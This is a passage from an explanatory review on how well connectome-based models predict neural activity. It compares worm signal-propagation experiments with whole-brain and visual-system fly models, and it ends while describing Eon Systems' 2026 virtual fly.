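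A connectome also leaves out the electrical properties of the cells. If neuron B responds only to inputs above a certain size, and neuron A's signal is smaller than that, the synapse from A to B will have no visible effect. A single worm neuron can carry separate signals in different parts of its branches, as Haspel and colleagues note, so a model may need more than one number per neuron. Microscopists also missed some gap junctions, so the equations lack a term for each of those.

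Neuropeptides add another layer of signalling. The worm's genome codes for more than 300 of them and about 150 receptors, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite a survey that found 461 working peptide-receptor pairs. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the resulting "wireless" network. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that the average neuron has more peptide connections than synaptic ones. Many of these peptide connections may carry no signal most of the time, since a neuron can have the right receptor for a peptide that seldom reaches it.

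Synapses also vary between individual worms. Maps revealed how much only after *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) had described the connections as stereotyped. The 2011 paper also described a wiring diagram as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but possibly not sufficient, and that view has held up well.

### Switching on one neuron at a time

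Randi and colleagues engineered worms in which each neuron makes a fluorescent calcium sensor and a protein that lets light activate the neuron. Coloured markers let the team tell the neurons apart. The worms were awake but immobilised under a microscope that filmed the head twice a second. Every 30 seconds a computer picked a neuron, mostly at random, and aimed a cell-sized laser spot at it for up to half a second. The team recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, which allows at most about 9,000 stimulations in total.

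The pooled data from all the worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head, with between one and 59 measurements per pair. The team called a pair functionally connected if the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to stand out from recordings without any stimulation. Only 1,310 pairs (6%) met this strict standard. Many of the other 94% also failed the matching test for having no connection, so they could not be classified either way.

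A functional connection can run through other neurons, and the shortest anatomical route between functionally connected pairs averaged 2.1 steps. Anatomy predicted the general pattern. Neurons joined directly by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the wiring diagram. But many directly joined pairs met the test for having no functional connection. Some of these pairs may have inhibitory connections that the method could not detect, because inhibition can be seen only in a neuron that is already active, and the worms showed very little spontaneous activity during these recordings.

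To get a fairer prediction from the anatomy, the team simulated signals travelling along every route at once. Their model took the strengths of its connections from the connectome and their signs from gene activity, and used common assumptions for the timing. This is close to what someone could build with only a good wiring diagram. Pairs of neurons that the model predicted would respond strongly tended to have larger measured responses. Across all pairs, however, its R² was below zero, which means its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

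Agreement may have been poor because the team had chosen the wrong connection strengths and signs. They therefore fitted both to the measured responses, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. This is stronger evidence that something was missing, but not proof, because the fitting relied on simplifying assumptions and the model's equations could still have been wrong.

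### Signals without synapses

Neuropeptides were an obvious candidate explanation for the mismatch. Neurons release them from small packets called dense-core vesicles, and they can drift to cells some distance away. The team repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts this release. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected in the mutants, and their signals matched the anatomy better than those of normal worms did.

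The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has only a few, weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that switching it on would have no effect on the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The anatomical routes from RID to these neurons are at least two steps long, and the shortest ones depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

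The team then searched for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but passed the test for having no connection in the mutants. They found 53, and most had a matching peptide and receptor. Their signals arrived about as quickly as those between other functionally connected pairs, which is surprising because peptides have to drift between cells and biologists have usually thought of them as slow modulators. A model that treats peptides as a slowly changing background will therefore miss some signals that arrive within seconds.

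Most of the mismatch probably comes from something other than these signals, such as wrong connection strengths, missing gap junctions or bad assumptions about the cells. The 53 pairs are only about 4% of the 1,310, although the true number is probably higher because the search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. The mutants are better evidence, because signals in them still agreed poorly with the anatomy. The mutation also disrupts the release of monoamines such as dopamine, so peptides may not account for its whole effect.

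The experiment has other limits. The engineered worms were sluggish even before they were immobilised, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their neurons may signal somewhat differently from a healthy worm's. Switching on one neuron at a time also can't show how a cell responds to two inputs at once. And responses between the same pair of neurons often varied in size, timing and even sign from one trial to the next.

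The atlas nevertheless predicted correlations in spontaneous neural activity better than the worm's wiring did. In separate recordings, the team measured which neurons' activity rose and fell together when nobody was stimulating them. Raw synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly. The simulation based on anatomy did somewhat better, and one built from the measured responses did best, especially when the team drove it through a well-chosen set of six neurons.

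### Why the wiring still helps

In late 2024 the laboratory released two follow-up studies, both described by The Transmitter. In one, Sophie Dvali and colleagues looked beyond individual pairs of neurons and found that the wiring mostly doesn't show which groups work together. The groups in the anatomical map did not overlap with those in the functional map, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The two maps also had mostly different hubs, meaning neurons with unusually many connections.

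The other study, by Matthew Creamer and colleagues, found stronger evidence that the connectome predicts activity. It trained a model on part of the 2023 data and tested it on the rest. Training set the connection strengths, but signals could travel only along connections in the wiring diagram. The model predicted the responses of neurons both with and without a direct link to the stimulated cell. It did poorly when Creamer scrambled the wiring or allowed connections between any two neurons. Andrew Leifer, who runs the laboratory, concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

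This seems to contradict the 2023 result, since that team had also fitted the strengths of the anatomical connections and still got poor agreement. The most likely explanation is that the newer model describes changes over time more flexibly, for instance when a neuron excites a neighbour that then silences it. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who took part in neither study, pointed out that researchers can't tell which pathways produce the model's predictions. Those pathways may not be the ones the worm uses.

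The comparison with scrambled wiring also depends on how the wiring is scrambled. If scrambling changes how many connections each neuron has, the model may do worse for that reason alone, and exactly which neurons connect to each other may matter less than it seems. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) separates these two effects in a model of the fly larva's brain. It attributes the overall size of the response to the number and weight of each neuron's connections, and the routing of particular inputs to the exact wiring. If this holds more widely, connection counts contain information about a nervous system, but not about where particular signals go.

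Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out in theory how many neurons one must record to determine what the wiring does not specify. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for the animal, and a "student" network with the same connections but without the teacher's single-neuron properties, such as how strongly each cell responds to its input. They then adjusted the student's properties until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also reproduced the activity of the rest.

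With enough recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance. The number required depended on the dimensionality of the activity rather than the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly how many independent patterns are needed to describe what the whole network is doing. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of five patterns, recording a modest number of them may be enough to work out the rest. Without the connectome, the student could match the recorded neurons but not predict the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the larva's movement circuit and one from the adult's sense of direction.

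This is encouraging for large brains, where nobody can record every cell. But the teacher was an artificial network of the same kind as the student, and the student had a perfect copy of its wiring. A worm modeller has an imperfect map, is unsure which connections excite and which inhibit, and has to choose equations for the cells without knowing whether they are right. Beiran also found, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, that the connectome alone is often not enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network has to perform a particular task. Fly modellers have done well with few fitted numbers (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*), so the worm may be an unusually difficult case.

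Modellers have begun to use the 2023 atlas as a benchmark. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, simulates the neurons that control whether the worm crawls forward or backward. It stimulates them one at a time and compares the simulated responses with the measured ones. This is a harder test than matching correlations, because the model has to get the direction of each effect right.

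### Prediction from recordings alone

Another approach is to ignore the wiring, as Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*. They trained their networks on recordings of 284 worms from eight public datasets. Some worms were moving, some were asleep, and others were immobilised or being stimulated. The researchers divided the recordings into steps of two-thirds of a second, and the networks learned to predict the next step. Each recording included between 23 and 179 identified neurons.

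Neural activity changes slowly at this scale, so a prediction of no change is hard to beat. Its error was 0.03541, and a simple linear model only reduced this to 0.03533. Among the larger networks, only the recurrent ones, which carry information forward from step to step, beat the no-change prediction. The test was also fairly easy, because the networks trained on the first half of each recording and then predicted the second half, so they were never tested on an unfamiliar worm.

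Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the estimate of 8,400 worms themselves, and it does not appear in the original study. They assumed that the networks now predict 20 steps ahead, though it may be as many as 30, and worked out how much data would be needed to predict 180 steps, or two minutes. For the type of network that improved fastest, the error fell in proportion to D^−0.65, where D is the amount of data. If predicting nine times as far requires a ninth of the error, D has to grow by a factor of 9^(1/0.65), or about 29, which means going from 284 worms to roughly 8,400.

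The result changes a great deal with small changes in the inputs:

| Steps predicted now | Exponent | Worms needed for 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.65 | about 4,500 |
| 20 | −0.65 | about 8,400 |
| 20 | −0.50 | about 23,000 |
| 20 | −0.40 | about 69,000 |

Simeon and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.40 for the type of network that improved slowest, and −0.50 is a value in between. The weakest assumption is that cutting the error to a ninth extends the range ninefold. If small errors grow exponentially, as they do in weather forecasts, each ninefold cut in the error adds only a fixed number of steps, and two minutes could be out of reach. Part of the activity may also be random, in which case the error will stop falling at some point however many worms the networks learn from. The study is good evidence that more recordings would help, but the figure of 8,400 is too uncertain to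 use in a budget.

Networks of this kind might become excellent predictors without revealing much about the worm's nervous system. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) goes further in this direction. It predicts a worm's movements from neural recordings not used in training. To make the problem manageable, it treats neurons as independent of one another given what the worm is doing, and so ignores the connections between them. This is sensible for predicting movement, but such a model could not show what would happen if someone cut a synapse.

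### Plans to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues treat each neuron as a function that turns the activity of its inputs into an output, whether the signals arrive through synapses or as peptides. They plan to measure that function for every neuron and muscle cell, then connect the functions in a computer and attach them to a simulated body.

In a simulated network of 100 neurons, the group found that longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, while artificial stimulation improved them greatly. The 2023 atlas used stimulation, but it gives only the average effect of one neuron on another, and the real effect may depend on what other neurons are doing. Haspel and colleagues therefore propose to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light. A flash would activate about two neurons per worm, and the combination would vary between worms. Ten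 paralysed worms would lie side by side under a microscope while a machine moved new ones into place.

They estimate that this would take about 900,000 seconds of recording, or 250 hours (the paper mistakenly says 250 days). That could be 10 seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One setup could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so it could finish in less than two years. The 2023 atlas already used up to 75 hours of recordings. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated a worm neuron's responses are. The microscopes would also have to film at least 10 times a second, and preferably 100, whereas those used for the atlas filmed twice a second.

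If the estimate is even roughly right, a determined laboratory could measure a worm in a few years. The resulting model would still lack learning, which the plan leaves out because it takes longer than the short experiments allow. Haspel and colleagues also accept that the method seems infeasible for human cortical neurons, which have around 10,000 inputs each. They hope instead that studying the worm will show biologists how to predict a neuron's responses from a connectome with the relevant molecules marked on it, since anatomists can make such maps of much larger brains.

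*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a later proposal by Boyden and colleagues in The Transmitter, is built around that hope. Researchers would stimulate and record the neurons of a living worm, then preserve the same animal, expand its tissue and map both its wiring and its molecules under a microscope. Without activity and structure from the same animal, nobody can tell whether a mismatch between predicted and recorded activity comes from a bad theory or from differences between two animals. As a stringent test, modellers would remove an ion channel from the simulated worm, predict how its activity changes, and compare the prediction with the activity of a living worm that lacks the same channel.

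## Two models built from the fly's wiring

Two models from 2024 built from the fruit fly's wiring did surprisingly well, even though the fly's nervous system is far larger than the worm's. One covers almost the whole brain and has a single fitted parameter. The other covers part of the visual system, and its builders found the missing parameters by training it to detect motion. Unlike BAAIWorm's team, neither team fitted individual connection strengths to neural recordings.

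### How complete the maps are

FlyWire is an online project in which laboratories, trained proofreaders and volunteers corrected a computer's tracing of every neuron in one adult female fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 54.5 million synapses between the brain's neurons. Software had detected about 130 million synapses in the same images. It could assign the sending side to a proofread neuron about 94% of the time, but the receiving side only about 45%. Most receiving sides sit on fine twigs, and proofreaders had not reattached many of these to their neurons.

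The number of synapses in the fly's brain, the S in the forecasters' recipe, is therefore either 54.5 million or 130 million, depending on whether one counts only the synapses between identified neurons. If computing power doubles every year, the difference shifts a forecast by little more than a year. The difference matters more to a modeller, who has to leave out more than half of the synapses. But if the missing synapses are spread fairly evenly, the relative strengths of the connections will still be about right, and the modeller can compensate by making each remaining synapse stronger.

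Two later maps add the ventral nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped the whole central nervous system of a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. They detected 312 million receiving sites, and 40.1% of the connections, or about 125 million, had identified neurons on both sides. Januszewski and Jain (2026) gave the same number in *A connectomics milestone* when the map appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) presents a female's brain and nerve cord together, with more of the synapses still unassigned.

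| Map | Region | Neurons | Synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, 2024 | female brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million (42%) |
| Male, 2026 | brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 125 million (40%) |
| Female, 2026 | brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | 18% |

The male map has only a fifth more neurons than FlyWire's but more than twice as many synapses. The nerve cord explains part of this difference, and differences in imaging and detection probably explain much of the rest. So the fly's synapse count, like the worm's, is still unsettled.

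### One strength for every synapse

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated all 127,400 neurons in an earlier release of the FlyWire map. Each is a point neuron, which has no shape and which a few changing quantities describe completely. Here there are two, and they obey the same equations in every neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

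dg/dt = −g / τ

The neuron's voltage is v, its resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the combined input from other neurons, also in millivolts. In the first equation, v moves towards V_rest + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. In the second, g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, and v returns to V_rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because it adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards rest.

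When a neuron fires, the input g of each of its partners jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

w = ± N × 0.275 mV

where N is the number of synapses between the two. The sign depends on the transmitter that the sending neuron releases, which a program had predicted from the appearance of its synapses. The team gave a plus to neurons that release acetylcholine and a minus to those that release GABA or glutamate. Neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7% of the total, also got a plus, although the team expected the model to represent them less well.

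These numbers make neurons hard to fire. The threshold is only 7 mV above rest, but the input fades before the voltage has fully responded to it, so a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron. If the sending neuron fires 100 times a second, roughly 50 synapses are enough. Connections in the fly's brain typically have fewer than 10 synapses, so most neurons need input from several active partners at once to fire. This keeps activity from spreading through the whole brain whenever a few neurons fire.

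The model has one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse, which nobody had measured. The team chose 0.275 mV using the response of MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. At that value, driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second makes MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other constants came from earlier experiments and models. One fitted number is remarkably few, but the model also falsely assumes that all 127,400 neurons have the same threshold, leak and timing.

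In each experiment, the team made a chosen group of neurons fire at random moments at a set average rate, and recorded which other neurons fired over the next second. They repeated each experiment 30 times. They could also silence a neuron by removing its output and see whether the rest of the circuit still worked.

### Feeding, grooming and 164 predictions

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis to eat. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 times a second, 455 did. Members of the team had already found ten cell types in living flies that respond to sugar and can trigger the extension. All ten responded in the model, and activating eight of them made MN9 fire. Flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar, and silencing three of those five in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than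 20%.

This result depended on the wiring. With the real connection weights, driving the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 every time. When the team shuffled the weights at random, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations. As with the scrambled worm wiring, this comparison doesn't show which features of the network the circuit depends on.

A broader test used 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region. The team chose them because genetic tools could target them, not because anybody expected them to affect feeding. They engineered flies in which light activated one cell type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted the part of the proboscis that MN9 controls.

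| | Fly lifted it | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%, but most types do nothing to the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. A fairer measure is how well the model found the types that worked. It picked out 11 types, and ten of them worked, while 11 types picked at random would have included one or two that worked. It missed four of the 14 types that worked.

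Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. Without the screen of 106 cell types, the figure falls to 84%, which implies that about 49 of the other 58 predictions were correct. The 84% is more informative, although the team already knew the results of some of these experiments when they built the model.

The model's most convincing predictions are the surprising ones, such as its prediction about taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e. Earlier work had linked these neurons to attraction to mildly salty food, but in the model they inhibited MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. When the team activated them with light in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but flies still responded to a strong one. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both solutions, as the model had also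 predicted.

The team also looked for neurons that flies need to respond to water. They silenced six that the model predicted were necessary, and silencing five of them made flies less likely to extend the proboscis. They silenced five more that responded to water in the model but weren't predicted to be necessary, and silencing four of those made no difference. The model also suggested that sugar-sensing neurons contribute to the water response, which nobody had shown before. Flies did respond less to water when the team silenced those neurons.

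Antennal grooming is a cleaner test because the team had set the synaptic strength using a different circuit, the one for feeding. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae make a fly clean them with its legs. In the model, the team activated 147 of these neurons and looked for the cells linking them to aDN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. Of the 300 most active neurons, only four besides aDN1 itself could activate it, and two of those barely did. Biologists already knew that the other two, aBN1 and aDN2, belonged to the grooming circuit.

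The model also predicted how two groups of antennal neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, affect aBN1 better than synapse counts alone would. In the model, JO-CE activated aBN1 strongly and JO-F hardly at all, and calcium imaging in living flies showed the same. Both groups connect directly to aBN1, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78, so the counts alone would suggest that JO-F activates it only a little less. JO-F probably has little effect because it also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the model let JO-F activate aBN1, but the team had not yet tried this in a fly.

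The exact strength of a synapse did not matter very much. Raising it by 30% reduced agreement with experiments from 91% to 88%, and lowering it by 30% reduced agreement to 85%, once the team had adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Making inhibition stronger or weaker relative to excitation had a similarly small effect. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits mattered more. Glutamate can do either in the fly, and when the team treated it as excitatory, the bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

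These results are good evidence that a wiring diagram with signs is nearly enough to model some reflexes. Because the model has no branches or ion channels, the results also suggest that f, the amount of computation per signal, can be low for such reflexes. But feeding and grooming are a tiny part of what a fly does. Both circuits start from known sensory neurons and end at known outputs, and most tests measured only whether an output neuron fired or fired less. The flies in the feeding experiments were stuck to glass slides with nail polish. The model doesn't learn, and nobody has shown that its 127,400 neurons together would produce anything like a fly's behavior over a day.

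### What the model cannot represent

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. Real neurons often fire without any obvious input, and inhibiting them then has a visible effect. This difference probably explains one of the model's mistakes, which involves a cell type called Phantom. Activating Phantom in a living fly makes the fly extend its proboscis, even though Phantom appears to be inhibitory. Phantom connects strongly to Scapula, which also appears to be inhibitory, and Scapula connects to Roundup, which drives MN9. If Scapula normally inhibits Roundup, then Phantom could trigger feeding by inhibiting Scapula. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

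The model also wrongly predicted that Usnea, a cell type flies need in order to respond to sugar, was unimportant. The team suspected that Usnea signals with a neuropeptide, so they reduced the activity, only in Usnea, of a gene that fly neurons need to process neuropeptides. The flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model has no neuropeptides or other neuromodulation, so it can't represent hunger unless a modeller changes the activity of particular neurons by hand. It also has no gap junctions, because the FlyWire images are not sharp enough to show them.

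Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they prefer to interpret large differences between conditions. They also expect it to handle precise timing poorly, although a similar model reproduced the activity of the ring of neurons that tracks the fly's heading. So the model is good for deciding which neurons to investigate next, but it falls well short of an emulation, because a model neuron can fire in the right experiment without matching the real neuron's activity from moment to moment.

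### Learning to see from an animated film

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system, which has a repeating structure. A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and each facet has a column of neurons behind it with much the same cell types and connections as its neighbours. The team combined the wiring from several partial maps, which predate FlyWire's, into one standard column and repeated it 721 times. The resulting network has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

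Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike, so the model uses graded voltages. For neuron i,

τ × dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V_rest + Σⱼ α × σ × N × f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds, and V_rest is its resting voltage. The sum runs over the neurons j that connect to this neuron. N is the number of synapses, σ is +1 or −1, and α is the strength of a single synapse. The function f is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so a neuron with a low voltage sends no signal. The last term, eᵢ, is the light input, which only the photoreceptors receive.

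N came from the maps and σ mostly from data on gene activity, which left τ, V_rest and α unknown. All neurons of one type share the same τ and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another share the same α, so the model has 734 free parameters: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synaptic strengths. (There are 64 cell types, but one of them, CT1, counts twice. This neuron spans the whole visual field, and its parts work so independently that the team gave it a separate compartment for each column in two regions.) Without the wiring or these shared values, a network of this size would have about 2.2 billion free parameters.

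The team found the 734 values by training the network to estimate the direction and speed of motion in each part of a moving picture. They used 23 scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, sampled as a fly's eye would sample them. A small artificial network, the decoder, converted the neurons' activity into these estimates. The decoder received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the fly network had to compare past and present. A standard training algorithm adjusted the 734 values to reduce the error in the estimates.

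The training used no recordings of neural activity, so the team could test the model against recordings from 26 published studies. They trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the ten that did best on the task. Biologists knew whether 32 of the cell types respond to light getting brighter (ON cells) or darker (OFF cells). The typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30.

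The models also developed the fly's motion detectors. In the fly, cells called T4 respond to moving bright edges and cells called T5 to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The models' T4 and T5 cells had the same preferences, and the cells that supply their input had no preferred direction, as in the fly. The models' T4 cells detected direction by a mechanism that experiments had already found in flies. Each cell receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point. When an edge moves in the preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition. When it moves in the opposite direction, the two overlap and largely cancel.

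The models were wrong about an input cell called Tm4, predicting the opposite of its measured response to a flash from a single point of light. They also predicted a preference for motion in several other cell types, but nobody had tested this. One of these, TmY3, receives no input from other known motion detectors, so it might be part of a separate pathway, or the prediction might be wrong.

### What training added to the wiring

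Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the information to see which mattered. With the full wiring and its signs but random values for the 734 parameters, the models still predicted ON and OFF cells well. They poorly predicted which cells detect motion and in which direction, so this more complicated property also required training.

When the team let training choose which connections excite and which inhibit, the models no longer predicted the ON and OFF cells accurately. The exact number of synapses mattered less. Models given only which neurons connect, without the synapse counts, could still identify the motion detectors but often got their preferred direction wrong. Predictions were also poor when the models had only the connections between cell types, or when they had the full wiring but all excitatory cells had to share one set of properties and all inhibitory cells another.

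This last result can be reconciled with the model by Shiu and colleagues, which gives all neurons the same properties, because the two teams modeled tasks that depend on timing to different degrees. A motion detector has to compare signals that arrive at slightly different times, so it matters a lot whether a cell is fast or slow. Timing matters much less for whether a taste of sugar eventually makes MN9 fire.

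The wiring and training did not lead all 50 versions of the model to the same solution. The versions fell into three groups according to the behaviour of T4c, a subtype that prefers upward motion in the fly. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the film task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was less than half a percent higher with the direction reversed than with it correct. The decoder can probably learn to use a reversed signal almost as easily as a correct one.

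This is the same problem as in the two-neuron circuit, on a much larger scale. But a little extra data can narrow down the models considerably, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also suggests. In the models with a reversed T4c, two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their ON and OFF preferences. Measuring the direction that T4c prefers in a real fly is therefore enough to rule out the wrong models for all three cell types.

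The team suspected that the method works because real neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others. To test this, they trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each as an unknown brain, and tried to recover its activity from its wiring and its task. The recovered activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the original when each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when each had 80%. When the team also supplied a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was. Synapse counts in the fly provide more information than wiring alone but less than these estimates, because they give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not the absolute strengths.

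### Two ways to fill in missing numbers

Shiu and colleagues assumed that the missing numbers are the same everywhere. This takes very little data, and the resulting model can simulate any brain circuit with identifiable inputs. Its errors are also easy to trace, as the case of Phantom shows. But if the model gets a circuit wrong, researchers can adjust only one number, which affects every synapse.

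Training can find different values for different cells, but only if the modeller knows what the circuit is for. Detecting motion is a clear task with correct answers that a computer can check. The right task is much less obvious for the neurons that control courtship, or for the 32,388 that lie entirely within the central brain. The visual system is also easier to fit because it contains hundreds of near-identical copies of the same circuit, which few other parts of the brain do. The model therefore has only 734 parameters for 45,669 neurons, or about one for every 60 neurons.

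The visual model is encouraging for anyone who hopes to save computation by copying a brain's weights. An ordinary artificial network with the same repeating layout would have had about 3 million parameters to fit, and the map of the fly reduced this to 734. The team still had to train those 734 on an artificial task.

### Why the fly did better than the worm

Oddly, a model with one fitted number predicted the fly's feeding circuit fairly well, while a worm model with many fitted strengths agreed poorly with the atlas of Randi and colleagues. Shiu and colleagues point to signals outside the synapses, which they expect their model to handle badly, but the experiments on mutant worms suggest that these signals can't fully explain the difference.

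Much of the difference probably comes from how the models were tested. The worm model had to predict the size of the response for thousands of pairs of neurons, most of which responded weakly or not at all. The fly model mainly had to predict whether particular neurons would respond, and whether one of two known output neurons would fire. Nobody has measured how well it predicts response sizes across thousands of pairs of neurons, and its builders don't trust its firing rates. The worm model might also have done reasonably well on yes-or-no questions about a few well-chosen reflexes.

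It was also easier to choose suitable circuits in the fly. Feeding and grooming rely on short paths from sensory neurons to outputs, and biologists had studied them for years. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* gives one reason a crude model could work on these circuits. In its simulation of the fly's wiring, activity is best described by small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another, so errors elsewhere in the brain may have little effect on a single reflex. However, a similar analysis of the worm also found small, separate circuits, so this doesn't explain why the worm would be harder to simulate.

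A modeller faces roughly the same number of unknown connection strengths per neuron in the fly as in the worm. Counting only connections of at least five synapses, Dorkenwald and colleagues found that the typical neuron inside the fly's brain has 11 input partners and 13 output partners. The figures for the worm are 10 and 19. The fly's neurons do, however, form a far smaller fraction of all possible connections.

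A more promising explanation is that the fly has many neurons of each type and many synapses in its important connections. If the map misses a few synapses out of 80, little changes. In the worm, a single contact may be the only link between two neurons, and another worm may lack it. The worm also has only about 300 neurons in more than 100 classes, so a mistake about one cell is often a mistake about its whole class. When FlyWire's researchers compared their map with an earlier map of half of another fly's brain, the strong connections mostly matched. The signs of the connections may also be more reliable in the fly, although the glutamate experiment shows how much damage wrong signs can do.

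If this is right, a larger nervous system could in some respects be easier to simulate than a smaller one, because errors in individual neurons average out. That would help efforts to simulate a mouse. But the evidence comes from only two reflexes and one part of the visual system. A fair comparison would need the same test in both animals, such as an atlas of the fly's responses like the one for the worm.

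### From the brain to the legs

The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so a model built from it can activate the neurons that send commands to the body but can't show how the nerve cord responds to those commands. Even so, Sapkal and colleagues used the whole-brain model to study walking. A fly slows down or stops when it tastes sugar. According to Shiu and colleagues, Sapkal's team activated walking neurons and sugar-sensing neurons in the model at the same time, and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking.

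With the maps that include the nerve cord, researchers can follow a signal all the way to the muscles. The female map's team started with a simpler calculation than a spiking simulation. They inject a steady signal into one neuron and let it spread through the network. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a connection's weight is its share of all the synapses the receiving neuron gets. The first neuron's "influence" on a target neuron is the target's activity once the network has settled, measured on a logarithmic scale. This takes so little computation that the team calculated about 24 billion of these scores, for nearly every pair of neurons in the animal.

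Sensory neurons in a body part usually have the strongest influence on that part's motor neurons. A leg, for example, has its own short loops from sensation to movement. Neurons that run up and down the neck link these loops into larger groups for behaviours such as walking, escape and feeding. The brain regions for learning and navigation appear to supervise the loops without being essential for each action. If so, even an accurate model of the brain alone would leave out much of the circuitry for walking.

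Berg and colleagues used a different calculation on the male's map. They treated each connection as a pipe whose capacity depends on its number of synapses, and calculated the maximum flow from each sense to each group of muscles. The neurons that run through the neck were the main bottleneck. Most specialised in one sense or one part of the body, but not both.

Neither calculation accounts for whether a connection excites or inhibits. This matters in the grooming circuit, where JO-F has 78 synapses onto aBN1. An unsigned score would suggest a strong effect, but the spiking model correctly predicted almost none. The researchers who developed the influence scores say they are no substitute for experiments. The scores are also poorly suited to predicting walking itself, because each leg has to alternate between pushing and swinging, and a score based on settled activity does not capture rhythm.

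## The virtual fly of 2026 and the worm brain that walked a fly's body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to emulate brains, connected the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues to a simulated body. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and then eating, while simulated neurons light up next to it. On 8 March the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

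The brain model contributed much less to the fly's behaviour than the video suggests. It is very simple, with point neurons, a single fitted number and no learning. Andregg argued that the fly's behaviour shows how much information lies in the wiring rather than in the details of the neurons, which would make larger brains easier to emulate. It would also matter for forecasts of AI, because if such a crude model could control a whole fly, then f, the computation spent on each signal, could be very low.

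### One trip around the loop

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from 10 March, describes a closed loop between a brain model and a virtual body. The brain model responds to the latest sensations, its outputs move the body for 15 milliseconds, and the program passes the body's new sensations back to the brain model. This cycle repeats about 67 times per simulated second.

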